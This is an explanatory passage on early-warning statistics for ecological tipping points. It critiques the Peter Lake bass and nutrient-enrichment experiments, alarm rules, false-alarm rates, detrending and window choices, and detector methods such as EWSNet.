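The Brock–Dechert–Scheinkman (BDS) test checks this by looking for sequences that nearly repeat. Suppose two randomly chosen days have similar leftover values 30% of the time. If the days are independent, the days that follow them should also match 30% of the time, so both pairs should match in about 9% of cases. If both match in 14% of cases, the models have missed a pattern. The researchers joined the three summers because the test needs a lot of data, and compared the result with 10,000 random shuffles.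 The p-value was 0.011 for Peter Lake and 0.184 for Paul Lake.

Carpenter and colleagues concluded that linear processes could not explain the indicators in Peter Lake, and that a regional cause such as weather would have produced a similar result in Paul. But a significant result in one lake and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the lakes differ. If both test statistics roughly follow a bell curve, these p-values correspond to results about 2.5 standard errors from what chance predicts in Peter and about 1.3 in Paul. The difference of 1.2 has a standard error of about 1.4, so a direct comparison would give a p-value of around 0.4. Paul's algae may have had a similar pattern that was slightly too weak for the test to detect.

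Even a clear difference between the lakes would not show that bass caused it. The team had no daily chlorophyll data from before 2008 to test, so it could not rule out that Peter Lake's algae already behaved nonlinearly. Because the test combined all three summers, it can't show whether the nonlinearity came before the food web changed. Cycles of grazing and regrowth are also nonlinear, even without a tipping point.

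### How well Paul Lake matches Peter Lake

The best evidence that Peter's algae were not always more variable comes from the three years before the experiment. Carpenter and colleagues report these figures from 15 weekly samples per lake each summer:

| Year | Standard deviation, Paul | Standard deviation, Peter | Coefficient of variation, Paul | Coefficient of variation, Peter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
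| 2005 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2006 | 2.44 | 1.45 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 2007 | 1.54 | 1.28 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The differences between the lakes in these years were reportedly small compared with those in 2009 and 2010, so a permanent difference is unlikely to have caused the signal. But Peter Lake's variance was about three times as high in 2005 as in 2007, even though no bass had been added. Some of that gap is sampling error, since 15 samples give an imprecise estimate of variance.

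Weekly samples also can't provide a baseline for the correlation between one day and the next. Daily sampling began only in 2008, and the 28-day windows left about four weeks of indicator values before the first bass arrived that July. The team had already added golden shiners, so even those values came from a disturbed lake.

Paul is well placed to serve as the reference lake because it is close enough to share Peter's weather and lies slightly upstream, so changes in Peter are unlikely to flow into it. But its fish make it less suitable. A reference lake should show what Peter would have done without more bass, and Paul had been full of bass for decades and resembled the lake that Peter was becoming. A cold spring that killed many young minnows could therefore upset Peter's food web and have little effect on Paul's.

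The lakes' nutrient levels didn't always change together. In 2008, their average phosphorus concentrations were nearly the same, at 6.7 milligrams per cubic metre in Peter and 6.4 in Paul. In 2009, when Peter's algae fluctuated strongly, the averages were 5.6 and 3.7. With 15 samples per lake, the wider gap could be chance, and the bass may have contributed to it by altering how the food web recycles nutrients. But algae need phosphorus, so the gap is another possible reason the lakes differed that summer.

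### How many false alarms one reference lake can reveal

A single reference lake provides little evidence about how often an alarm rule goes off in healthy lakes. Even if summers are independent, a rule with a false-alarm rate of 63% per summer would have a 5% chance of giving no alarms in Paul over three summers. Ruling out a rate above 10% with 95% confidence would take 29 summers without an alarm, from one lake or several. A rate measured in lakes full of bass might also be wrong for lakes full of minnows.

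Adding reference lakes would help even if researchers could treat only one lake. Suppose they choose one of 20 similar lakes at random, add bass to it and find that it gives the strongest warning. If the bass had no effect, the chance of that result would be one in 20, compared with one in two if there were only two lakes. The 19 reference lakes would need sensors and sampling but no added fish, so they would be much cheaper than 19 more treated lakes. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using networks of long-term monitoring sites for such comparisons, and a later enrichment experiment included a third lake.

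More treated lakes would be better still, but the cost rises quickly. One design in Carpenter, *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments*, uses five treated and five reference lakes to detect a change in how fast algae grow. It calls for tenfold changes in the weight of predatory fish for at least three to five years. Detecting a change in the variance of algae could well take more lakes, because a variance is harder to estimate than an average.

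### The case for whole lakes

Oksanen (2001) argues in *Logic of experiments in ecology* that ecologists should prioritize the right scale over replication. In the bass experiment, much of the change came from young bass that hatched and grew up in the lake. The minnows could hide near the shore or form shoals, and large *Daphnia* could avoid fish by moving to deeper water each day. Identical tanks could provide many replicates, but without these processes they would contain a different food web.

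Whole lakes are also exposed to natural weather, which matters because the method relies on random disturbances. Van de Leemput and colleagues warn that changes in the pattern of those disturbances can cause false alarms. Laboratory experiments under constant conditions cannot show how often this happens.

Hurlbert accepts that some unreplicated experiments on whole ecosystems have led to important discoveries. He disagrees with Oksanen about how to spend a limited budget, and prefers a few modestly replicated experiments to many unreplicated ones. Oksanen hoped researchers could combine the results of unreplicated experiments afterwards, but Hurlbert points out that combining very noisy estimates gives another noisy estimate.

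He also describes a compromise that would suit early-warning research, which is to treat several lakes at different strengths, one lake at each, and test whether the response increases with the treatment. For example, researchers could choose six minnow-dominated lakes and randomly assign each a different number of added bass, from zero to a hundred. Lakes with too few added bass to change the food web permanently could help show whether more variable algae warn of a tipping point or are just what happens when bass arrive. Ten more lakes treated like Peter could only confirm that adding bass makes algae more variable. A group of hungry but stable water fleas would have helped Drake and Griffen in the same way.

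## Stopping nutrient enrichment when the alarm fired

The bass experiment did not show whether acting on a warning could stop a shift. Fertiliser is easier to control than breeding fish, and in the summers of 2013 to 2015, the Peter Lake team added phosphorus and nitrogen to two lakes to cause cyanobacterial blooms. In 2015, they stopped adding nutrients to one lake because its statistics had crossed a preset boundary. According to the National Science Foundation's summary of the project, the team planned to keep treating the other lakes to see every possible response.

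### The same dose in two lakes

In the first attempt, in 2013, the team raised Peter Lake's nutrient dose week by week to leave enough days for the statistics, but *Long-term studies and reproducibility* (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019) reports that no bloom developed. In 2014, the team added a constant 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day, ten times the natural supply. They gave the same dose to Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown, and left Paul Lake unfertilised as the reference.

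Peter Lake bloomed after 70 days. Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015), in *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, found that the standard deviation and autocorrelation of chlorophyll and phycocyanin, a pigment typical of cyanobacteria, had risen more than 55 days before the bloom. Cyanobacteria did not bloom in Tuesday Lake, but autocorrelation still rose about 14 days after the first dose. The standard deviation did not rise until day 80, along with a modest increase in chlorophyll.

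Carpenter and colleagues count this as two correct forecasts, one of a bloom and one of no bloom. That is fair only if a warning requires both indicators to rise. The signals in Peter Lake came within about 15 days of the first dose, so autocorrelation alone would have looked much the same in both lakes in mid-June. Requiring both indicators is a sensible rule, but two lakes are too few to test it.

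Water colour may explain why Tuesday Lake did not bloom, because brown matter in the water absorbs light that algae need. Pace and colleagues estimate from weekly data on Peter Lake that a one-unit increase on their colour scale lowers chlorophyll by 55%. Peter Lake's colour was above 2 on that scale in 2013 and 2014, higher than in any earlier year they measured, and in both summers the lake had far less algae than its phosphorus supply would normally support.

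### How quickest detection compares the lakes

The team used quickest detection, the rule that Batt had applied to the bass experiment, to decide when an indicator had risen enough. Each day, they calculated the indicator over the previous 28 days in the fertilised lake and in Paul Lake. They then tested whether the fertilised lake's value better fitted Paul's level or a level two standard deviations higher.

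Suppose both possibilities follow bell curves with the same spread, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which the fertilised lake exceeds Paul's average. The probability of the observed value under the higher level, divided by its probability under Paul's level, is then

Λ = exp(2z − 2).

A value of z = 1 is halfway between the two levels and gives Λ = 1, which favours neither. The running score is again R today = (1 + R yesterday) × Λ. Suppose the indicator averages 0.8 in Paul Lake with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the alarm goes off when R reaches 100.

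| Day | Indicator in the fertilised lake | z | Λ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 7.4 | 144 |

The alarm goes off on day 5, although a reading of 1.2 on day 1 would have scored only 7.4. The same arithmetic makes the rule sensitive to permanent differences between lakes. If the fertilised lake had always been 1.5 standard deviations above Paul, R would pass 100 within five days even though nothing had changed.

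In his open notebook, Boettiger (2013) objected that the rule is designed to detect a sudden jump between two constant levels, whereas theory predicts that the indicators climb steadily. He also doubted that rolling standard deviations follow a bell curve or have the same spread in both lakes. Statisticians can calculate the boundary from the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept, but the lake researchers tried a range of boundaries and chose one where small changes made little difference.

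The rule can still work as a crude alarm, but researchers can't calculate its false-alarm rate from the formula and have to measure it in lakes. Paul Lake was at least a better reference here than in the bass experiment, because it was not already in the state that Peter Lake was approaching.

### The stop in June 2015

In 2015, the team returned to the constant dose of 3 milligrams of phosphorus, starting on 1 June (day 152). *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) describes an automated alarm system that continuously monitored algal pigments and oxygen saturation. The researchers stopped the additions on day 180, after four weeks and a total of 87 milligrams per square metre. According to *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019), they identified the warnings by increased autocorrelation, which earlier analyses had found in hand-sampled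 chlorophyll and in phycocyanin readings from sensors.

Algae were already plentiful when the alarm fired. Chlorophyll near the surface averaged 15.6 milligrams per cubic metre during the additions, compared with 1.7 to 9.7 in most summers without fertiliser. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (Pace et al., 2017) therefore describes a bloom that was reversed rather than prevented.

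Peter Lake had started to bloom, but after the additions stopped, its algal growth fell quickly and it came to resemble Paul Lake, as Samarrai (2017) reports in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*. Tuesday Lake, which the team kept fertilising, developed a large bloom. The researchers used Paul to see what a lake does without added nutrients and Tuesday to see what can happen if the additions continue.

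Pace told Samarrai that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. He said such systems can help to manage blooms if people can cut nutrients or treat the algae rapidly. Cutting nutrients rapidly is harder for a lake manager, who can't stop the runoff from a whole valley of farms, than it was for the researchers, who only had to stop adding fertiliser. Pace added that "it would be better to reduce nutrient inputs from the start".

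### Would the algae have declined anyway?

Algae that lose their nutrient supply usually decline, so the fall in Peter Lake might have followed a stop on almost any date. The weekly data that Pace and colleagues analysed make it possible to check this roughly. They fitted a model in which the logarithm of chlorophyll retains 79.5% of its deviation from one week to the next, and each milligram of phosphorus added per day raises it by 0.077 a week. The model contains no threshold. At the dose used in 2015, it gives these results:

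| Time since the first dose | Chlorophyll if feeding continues, relative to no feeding | Chlorophyll if feeding stops after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 7 weeks | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 weeks | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |

A model without a tipping point thus gives the same general outcome, with a decline after enrichment stops and further growth if it continues. The model is an average over many summers, including 2015, and can't reproduce a sudden bloom. Still, its results show that the decline alone isn't evidence that the alarm fired when the lake was near a tipping point.

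To show that the alarm improved the timing, the team would have needed a lake where they stopped adding nutrients without an alarm, or on a random date. The closest comparison is Peter Lake in 2014, which took 70 days to bloom at the same dose. A manager with only that record could have decided to stop after four weeks, and would have acted on the same day as one using the alarm. Stopping after six weeks might have worked just as well. However, the darker water in 2014 probably delayed the bloom, so a schedule based on that year might have been a poor guide in a clearer one.

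Tuesday Lake is weak evidence of what would have happened in Peter Lake if enrichment had continued. It had no cyanobacterial bloom in 2014 but a large one in 2015, so the same lake can respond to fertiliser very differently from year to year, and two different lakes could easily differ as much.

A better design would pair similar lakes, fertilise both, and stop adding nutrients to both when the alarm goes off in one of them. The stopping date would then depend on that lake's state and not on its partner's. If blooms were as rare in the partner lakes as in the lakes where the alarm went off, using the alarm to time the stop would have had no benefit over stopping on a fixed date.

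### A bloom that goes away

It's also doubtful that stopping enrichment averted a lasting change. Peter Lake received nutrients in nine summers between 1993 and 2015, including 555 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre in 1996, more than six times the total in 2015. Pace and colleagues found no sign that the added phosphorus carried over to the next year. Phosphorus averaged 13.7 milligrams per cubic metre in springs after fertilised summers and 13.3 in other springs, so it returned to normal even when nobody intervened. In seven of the nine summers, average chlorophyll also rose in proportion to the rate of nutrient addition, as it would in a lake without a threshold, although seasonal averages could hide a threshold crossed partway through the summer.

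Some lakes are much harder to restore after a late alarm. Batt and colleagues simulate one in which sediment releases stored phosphorus back into the water. The lake cannot stay clear once the yearly supply of phosphorus exceeds about 1.00 gram per square metre, and it is certain to clear again only if the supply falls below 0.52. Cutting the supply by a third after a late alarm would therefore leave the lake murky.

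They think the field experiment more closely resembles a different transition, in which colonial algae take over as nutrients increase and the plankton begin to cycle. They still consider this a critical transition, with warning signals in models. But a successful reversal in Peter Lake is weak evidence that someone could rescue a lake close to a fold, where being slightly late matters much more.

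### Did the alarm detect the fertiliser?

Fertiliser could raise both indicators without slowing the lake's recovery. Two weeks after fertilisation starts, half of the 28-day window still predates the first dose. If daily chlorophyll values are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and their average rises by 2 when fertilisation starts, the standard deviation across the window becomes 1.4 and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from zero to about 0.45. A comparison with Paul Lake can't reveal this error, because Paul Lake received no fertiliser.

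Researchers can reduce the problem by removing trends first. Batt and colleagues removed straight-line trends and daily cycles from the 2015 sensor readings, and the gap in autocorrelation between Peter and Paul lakes still increased sharply at every sampling interval they tried. This is good evidence that the signal was more than a steady rise in algae. But a straight line fits poorly when growth suddenly accelerates, and any trend left in the readings still raises autocorrelation.

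Weather can also affect the lakes unequally. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Heatwaves Been Stressing Lakes Out, Study Says* (2025) describes an analysis of 29 heatwaves in Peter, Paul and Tuesday Lakes over ten summers. Algae increased after 24 of them, by an average of 57% in the least affected lake and 183% in the most affected. Danny Szydlowski, who led the study, said the surges were larger when a heatwave followed a big dose of nutrients. A heatwave could therefore set off an alarm in a fertilised lake while Paul Lake hardly changed. That alarm wouldn't be evidence of critical slowing down, though it might still be useful, since a lake that reacts too strongly to heat is in worse shape than one that doesn't.

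As with the water fleas, a stressed but stable control group would help to settle the question. The controls could be lakes that receive some fertiliser every summer, but too little to cause a bloom. If they set off as many alarms as Peter Lake did, the system is detecting fertiliser rather than an approaching bloom.

### Alarms across many summers

In *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) combined all six enrichments, three summers in each of the two lakes. They report blooms in five. In all but one instance, at least one indicator gave a warning before the peak in chlorophyll, between 1 and 61 days ahead. More warnings preceded larger blooms, which is encouraging, but would also be expected if the alarms were responding to the growth of the algae.

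The standard of "at least one indicator" is easy to meet. The team tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of two or more pigments and of oxygen, which makes at least six indicators. If six independent indicators each had a 10% chance of a false alarm over a summer, at least one would go off in 47% of healthy summers.

The number of blooms also depends on the definition. The researchers had reported no bloom in Peter Lake in 2013 and no cyanobacterial bloom in Tuesday Lake in 2014, which would leave at most four in six. They must have counted one of those summers as a bloom in the later tally. If it was Tuesday Lake in 2014, the same early rise in autocorrelation that they first had to explain away later counted as a successful warning.

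The larger gap in earlier field tests was the lack of healthy summers. Buelo, Pace and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Temporal and Spatial Early Warning Statistics of Algal Blooms* that these tests had focused on systems known to be approaching a bloom. The team fertilised Peter Lake again in 2019, producing a large bloom, a crash and then a smaller bloom. They combined that summer's data with earlier records to get 18 lake-years, some with added nutrients and some without, and counted alarms in both groups.

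*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* (2022) reports very different results for the two indicators. Standard deviation triggered alarms 2.5 to 8.3 times as often when a lake was being pushed towards a bloom as when it wasn't, depending on the variable. Autocorrelation triggered alarms much less often, and its true alarms were no more frequent than its false ones for any variable.

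That is a problem for the 2015 intervention, because Batt and colleagues attribute the warning to autocorrelation. The decision to stop enrichment may still have been right, but given the later evidence, a rise in autocorrelation was a poor reason for it.

Even the better indicator leaves a manager with plenty of doubt. Suppose one lake in ten is heading for a bloom. An alarm that is 2.5 times as likely in such a lake as in other lakes raises the probability of a bloom from 10% to 22%, and one that is 8.3 times as likely raises it to 48%. This would justify taking more water samples or warning swimmers, but perhaps not an expensive treatment. The figures may also overstate the method's accuracy, since the lakes approaching blooms were the ones receiving fertiliser.

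### Lakes that nobody fertilised

Results from ordinary monitoring are mixed. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from lakes around the world and found few critical transitions. Most indicators predicted abrupt changes no better than chance, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers processed the data. Someone who applies the Peter Lake method elsewhere therefore can't assume that an abrupt change in the plankton is a critical transition.

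Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*, had more success with eight lakes in the United States. Threshold alarms detected more blooms than Kendall's tau trend tests, gave earlier warnings and produced fewer false alarms. This supports the Peter Lake team's choice of an alarm with a boundary over a trend test. Indicators based on the lakes' metabolism detected 86% of blooms, but the main warnings came from directly measured quantities, especially water temperature and chlorophyll. Warm water helps algae grow, so a warning from temperature may have nothing to do with slow recovery.

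### Peter Lake since 2024

In 2024, the researchers tested the effect of light directly by dyeing Peter Lake blue before fertilising it. Algae still bloomed and turned the lake green. Szydlowski (2025), in *A Case of the Blues*, suspects that rain kept washing out the dye, so the experiment is weak evidence against the idea that dark water protected the lake ten years earlier.

The bass experiment left open where the threshold lies. The team returned to that question in *Measuring Resilience and Stability with Dissolved Oxygen and pH Data* (Pace, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), using sensor readings from five summers of enrichment. When algae responded strongly, oxygen rose above 120% of saturation and pH often exceeded 9. The team fitted flexible curves to the daily averages and used them to derive a low-algae state, a high-algae state and an unstable threshold in between.

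If the method holds up, managers could measure how close a lake is to its threshold instead of inferring it from fluctuations. But the estimates were poor in summers when oxygen and pH changed only modestly or briefly, so the method works best once a lake has already bloomed. The lake was also accumulating phosphorus all summer, whereas the MIT group held the yeast at one dilution factor while mapping its two states. The lake's two apparent states could therefore partly reflect the increase from little phosphorus in June to much more in August. How fast researchers add the nutrients may also matter, a question Brock, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) take up in *Ecosystem Experiments*.

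## How analysts' choices can create or hide a warning

In Peter Lake, autocorrelation seemed to give a useful warning in 2015 but did poorly when researchers combined data from many summers. Reanalysing a single record can also change the conclusions, because analysts make many choices in turning raw readings into a reported warning.

| Choice | Options from the experiments so far |
|---|---|
| Variable | Algae, zooplankton or small fish |
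| Start and end dates | The whole record, or the last 20 days before a threshold |
| Detrending | None, a straight line or a smooth curve |
| Window length | 28 days of algae, or eight weekly counts of water fleas |
| Indicator | Variance, autocorrelation, skewness or a combination |
| Trend test | Kendall's tau, or a comparison with a reference lake |
| Alarm threshold | One or two standard deviations above the running mean |

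Most of these options are reasonable, and that is why the problem is hard to spot.

### Ninety analyses of one record

Suppose a researcher would accept any of three detrending methods, three window lengths, five indicators and two variables. That makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 90 possible analyses. If the lake is stable and each analysis has a 5% false-positive rate, 4.5 of the 90 will give a significant warning on average.

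If the 90 results were independent, the chance of at least one false warning would be 99%. But they all come from the same lake, so they tend to be wrong together. Many stable records would therefore give no false warnings, and a few would give dozens. Even if the 90 analyses were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance of at least one false warning would be 40%.

The researcher can have this problem without running all 90. She might plot the data, notice larger fluctuations in late June and choose a window that captures them. She runs only one test, but she would have run a different one if the fluctuations had grown in August instead. Statisticians call this forking paths. It makes a false warning more likely than the reported p-value implies, even when the researcher is honest.

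### Why overlapping windows produce trends

Rolling windows also make false warnings more likely. A 110-day summer gives 83 daily values of an indicator calculated over a 28-day window, but consecutive values share 27 of their 28 days of data, so the indicator drifts slowly up and down even in a stable lake.

The ordinary test for Kendall's tau assumes that the values are independent. For n independent values without a trend, the variance of tau is

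2(2n + 5) / [9n(n − 1)].

With n = 83, the standard deviation of tau is 0.075, so any tau above about 0.12 counts as a significant rise at the 5% level. But the summer is only long enough for about four windows that share no data. Four values can be ordered in 24 ways, so only a perfect rise, with a tau of 1, would be rare enough to be significant. The correct cut-off for the overlapping windows is below 1 but far above 0.12.

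Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured this effect in the harvest model from the first section. They simulated 400 records with a constant harvest, so any trend was due to chance. The share of records that exceeded a fixed value of tau rose from one in ten when each window covered 5% of the record to four in ten when each covered half.

They recommend a modified test that estimates how strongly the indicator's successive values are correlated and widens the expected spread of tau to match. In their simulations, the widened spread was much closer to the true one. Moving the window in bigger steps also helped, but a manager would wait longer for each new indicator value.

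Short records can hide a warning. In another set of simulations, the researchers raised the harvest steadily and detrended the results. With 2,000 or more readings per record, tau tended to be positive, as it should be. With 200 or fewer, it was about as likely to be negative as positive.

### Comparing a record with simulated ones

Another way to correct for overlap is to simulate records in which stability never changes. The researcher fits a simple model to the real record, such as the one from the first section with a constant λ, and uses it to generate 1,000 artificial records of the same length. She analyses each one in the same way as the real record. If 180 of them have a tau at least as high as the real record's, the p-value is 0.18. The windows overlap equally in the real and artificial records, so overlap no longer makes the p-value too small.

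Jarvis-Cross and colleagues did this for each of their eight water flea populations. They then repeated it with a model that predicts each value from the previous two, and reached the same conclusions.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods, which rearrange the real record instead of fitting a model. Phase randomisation splits the record into waves, keeps the strength of each wave and randomises its timing. Block bootstrapping builds a new record from randomly chosen stretches of the old one. Both largely preserve the correlation between nearby readings while removing any lasting rise in the fluctuations. Du Plessis and colleagues caution that phase randomisation may be unsuitable for records with gaps.

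A system may not be approaching a tipping point even if its record stands out from the simulated ones. The difference shows only that a model with constant stability and constant noise fits the record poorly. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, points out that steadily growing noise can produce a tau close to 1 with no threshold nearby. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no critical transitions.

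### Windows and detrending in the experiments

In the bass experiment, Carpenter and colleagues tried windows from 14 to 42 days and found that results were noisy with windows shorter than about 20 days. This is expected, because if daily readings are independent, the standard error of their lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.27 with 14 readings, 0.19 with 28 and 0.15 with 42. But a 42-day window gives no value until six weeks into the season, which in Peter Lake would be late June. The 28-day window was a sensible compromise, and trying other lengths was a good check on it.

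Detrending can hide a warning completely. In the simple model from the first section, suppose λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as a population approaches a threshold. An analyst removes the trend by subtracting from each daily reading the average of the five days centred on it. The formulas give these results, with variance in multiples of σ²:

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before detrending | 1.3 | 5.3 |
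| Variance after detrending | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Autocorrelation before detrending | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Autocorrelation after detrending | −0.10 | −0.01 |

The true variance quadruples, but the detrended variance falls by a quarter because subtracting a short moving average removes the slow fluctuations that indicate critical slowing down. A longer average would remove less of this signal but leave more of the ordinary trend in the data. That trend can raise both indicators by itself, as in a freshly fertilised lake.

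In the water flea epidemic experiment, Jarvis-Cross and colleagues found that subtracting a smooth curve from the data strengthened some trends and reversed others. They relied on the raw data because the experiment was short and had no seasons. Six-day windows gave results somewhat like those from the 15-day windows they had chosen, but with 30-day windows the indicators often fell over time. With ten indicators, three window lengths and the choice of whether to subtract the curve, they had 60 possible analyses for each population. They published the alternatives, so readers can see how much the results depend on these choices.

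The sampling interval mattered less in the 2015 fertilisation of Peter Lake. Batt and colleagues found that a widening gap in autocorrelation between Peter and Paul Lakes appeared at about the same time, between day 170 and day 175, whether they used five-minute readings or averages over an hour, a day or two days.

This is reassuring about one choice, but all four versions of the data describe the same bloom and use the same 28-day window. Autocorrelation in Paul Lake, the reference lake, also peaked around day 170, so its later fall probably caused part of the widening gap.

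### Dying and healthy beehives

Averaging appeared to have a larger effect in an experiment on honeybees. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed temperatures inside ten hives in northern Italy. Five collapsed after parasitic mites infested them, and the other five were treated for mites and survived.

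The researchers scored each indicator by how well its trend separated the two groups. The score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing case has a stronger trend than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1.

| Indicator | AUC with daily averages | AUC with 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
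| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Autocorrelation looks better than variance with daily averages but worse with 20-minute readings. But with five hives in each group, the AUC of a useless indicator has a standard error of about 0.19, so the differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators, and the results give no reason to trust any of them.

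Average temperature did best, but it would have made a poor alarm. Proverbio and colleagues set the alarm threshold using the same ten hives, which should have improved its performance. With 20-minute readings, the alarm eventually went off in all ten hives. With daily averages, it went off in all five healthy hives but only three of the five collapsing ones. Hives cool in late autumn whether or not they are dying, so without the healthy hives for comparison, the alarms in the collapsing hives would have looked like successful predictions.

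### Long-term records from nine lakes

O'Brien and colleagues tested warning methods on a much larger set of records. They used plankton data from nine monitored lakes, including Windermere in England, Lake Washington in the United States and Lake Kinneret in Israel. The records covered 9 to 30 years.

The analysts first had to decide which lakes had crossed a tipping point. They classified a change in a lake's total phytoplankton or zooplankton as a critical transition if it met three conditions. Abundance had to jump at some date, show a jump when plotted against a combined measure of temperature and nutrients, and cluster around two separate levels. Only four changes qualified, each in a different lake. In each of these lakes, only the phytoplankton or only the zooplankton met the conditions, so whether a lake counted as having a critical transition could depend on which of the two the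 analysts examined.

The researchers then divided the plankton by genus, which gave 44 records that preceded a transition and 242 that did not. They compared indicators for single genera with indicators that combined several, using rolling windows and expanding windows, which add new data without dropping the old. They also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained to detect approaching transitions.

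Combined indicators in expanding windows did best overall. They were right an estimated 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out 50%. Single-genus indicators in rolling windows were right only 29% of the time on yearly data.

Overall accuracy can also mislead when most records have no transition. A method that never gave a warning would have been right for 242 of the 286 records, or 85%. Missed transitions and false warnings are more informative:

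| Method | Data | Transitions detected | Transitions missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, original scale | Monthly | 92% | 8% | 80% |
| EWSNet, original scale | Yearly | 88% | 12% | 94% |
| EWSNet, rescaled | Monthly | 12% | 88% | 23% |
| EWSNet, rescaled | Yearly | 8% | 92% | 3% |
| Best all-round indicator | Monthly | 62% | 38% | 51% |
| Best all-round indicator | Yearly | 70% | 30% | 48% |

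The best overall indicator was based on the combination of genera with the highest autocorrelation, but it gave false warnings in about half of the records without a transition.

O'Brien and colleagues tried 16 combinations of detrending and seasonal adjustment on the monthly data and, for each type of method, kept the combination that best identified the real transitions. That should have raised the detection rates, perhaps at the cost of more false warnings, so careless processing doesn't explain these results.

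The methods may also be somewhat better than they look. The researchers describe their classification of the lakes as a best guess, so some apparent errors may come from mislabelled records. A single genus may also play little part in a change that affects the whole plankton. For rolling windows, the researchers compared each trend with trends in shuffled versions of the same record. Shuffling removes the correlation between successive readings, so the comparison was probably too lenient and produced extra false warnings.

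### Neural networks as detectors

A neural network like EWSNet is trained on thousands of simulated records, some approaching a tipping point and some not. It estimates the probability that a new record is approaching one. The analyst no longer has to choose an indicator or a window for each record, so fewer choices can affect the result.

But analysts still have to choose the training examples and how to prepare the data. In the lake comparison, training and testing EWSNet on records rescaled to run from 1 to 2 cut its detection rate on monthly data from 92% to 12%. Neither version was very useful, because EWSNet gave warnings for nearly everything on the original scale and hardly any after rescaling.

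Du Plessis and colleagues report that neural networks can outperform the usual indicators on records similar to their training data, but are prone to false positives on unfamiliar ones. They recommend training on a representative set of systems that are not approaching a tipping point. For a lake, those training data would have to cover storms, heatwaves and ordinary algal growth.

EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it to the system being studied. O'Brien and colleagues didn't do this because they wanted to test it as a general tool, so their results don't measure how well it would perform if tuned to one lake. But tuning requires realistic simulations of that lake, and O'Brien and colleagues question whether the network would add much for someone who already has a model that can produce them.

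### Studying only the systems that collapsed

A correctly run analysis can still mislead if researchers choose records because they ended in collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated populations that, like the yeast, shrink if they fall below a certain size. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations collapsed by chance.

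Variance and autocorrelation often rose before these collapses, and many of the trends were significantly stronger than in the populations that survived. A population far above the danger level tends to return to its usual size, so it collapses by chance only through a rapid series of declines. During those declines, each count is close to the one before and far from the usual level. This raises both indicators just before the collapse, as critical slowing down would.

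Boettiger and Hastings argue that each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse when the warning appeared, so its later collapse does not show that the warning was right. Someone who acted on every such warning would usually have acted unnecessarily.

The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that a suspect is probably guilty because the evidence against him would be unlikely if he were innocent. In a city of millions, several innocent people may fit a very specific description. Likewise, a chance collapse may be rare in any one population, but a researcher who searches the historical record for collapses will find some that happened by chance.

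This bias may help explain why published results look better than those from the lake comparison. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos et al. found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of the case studies they reviewed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately included records without transitions and found performance close to chance. Selection is probably only part of the reason, because ordinary lake monitoring is also noisier than many of the data sets in which warnings have worked.

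Experiments with replicates avoid the bias if researchers report every population. Dropping some populations afterwards, as in the *Didinium* experiment, can reintroduce it.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose the variable, window, indicator and alarm rule before collecting the data. The Peter Lake team did part of this in 2015 by setting the boundary for its quickest-detection alarm beforehand.

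Masuda's method also uses a fixed rule. It calculates the variance at successive levels of the driver and, after eight levels, starts testing whether the results fit a straight line or a curve that rises ever faster towards a tipping point. If the curve fits better by a set margin three times in a row, the method raises an alarm. It did so before the fold in all 100 simulated approaches, though the estimates at the earliest alarms placed the fold much too close.

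This rule avoids treating every steady rise in variance as a warning, but noise that grows at an accelerating rate could presumably still produce a false one. It also requires variance measurements at known levels of the driver, which the yeast researchers had but few managers would.

Researchers who can't settle on one analysis can run all the reasonable ones. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend such systematic checks. Suppose 30 of the 90 analyses of a lake give a warning, far more than the 4.5 expected by chance. Because the results are correlated, the researcher should also run all 90 analyses on each simulated stable record. If 8% of those records give at least 30 warnings, the p-value for the whole set is 0.08. The lake's result is then suggestive at best, even if some individual analyses have very small p-values.

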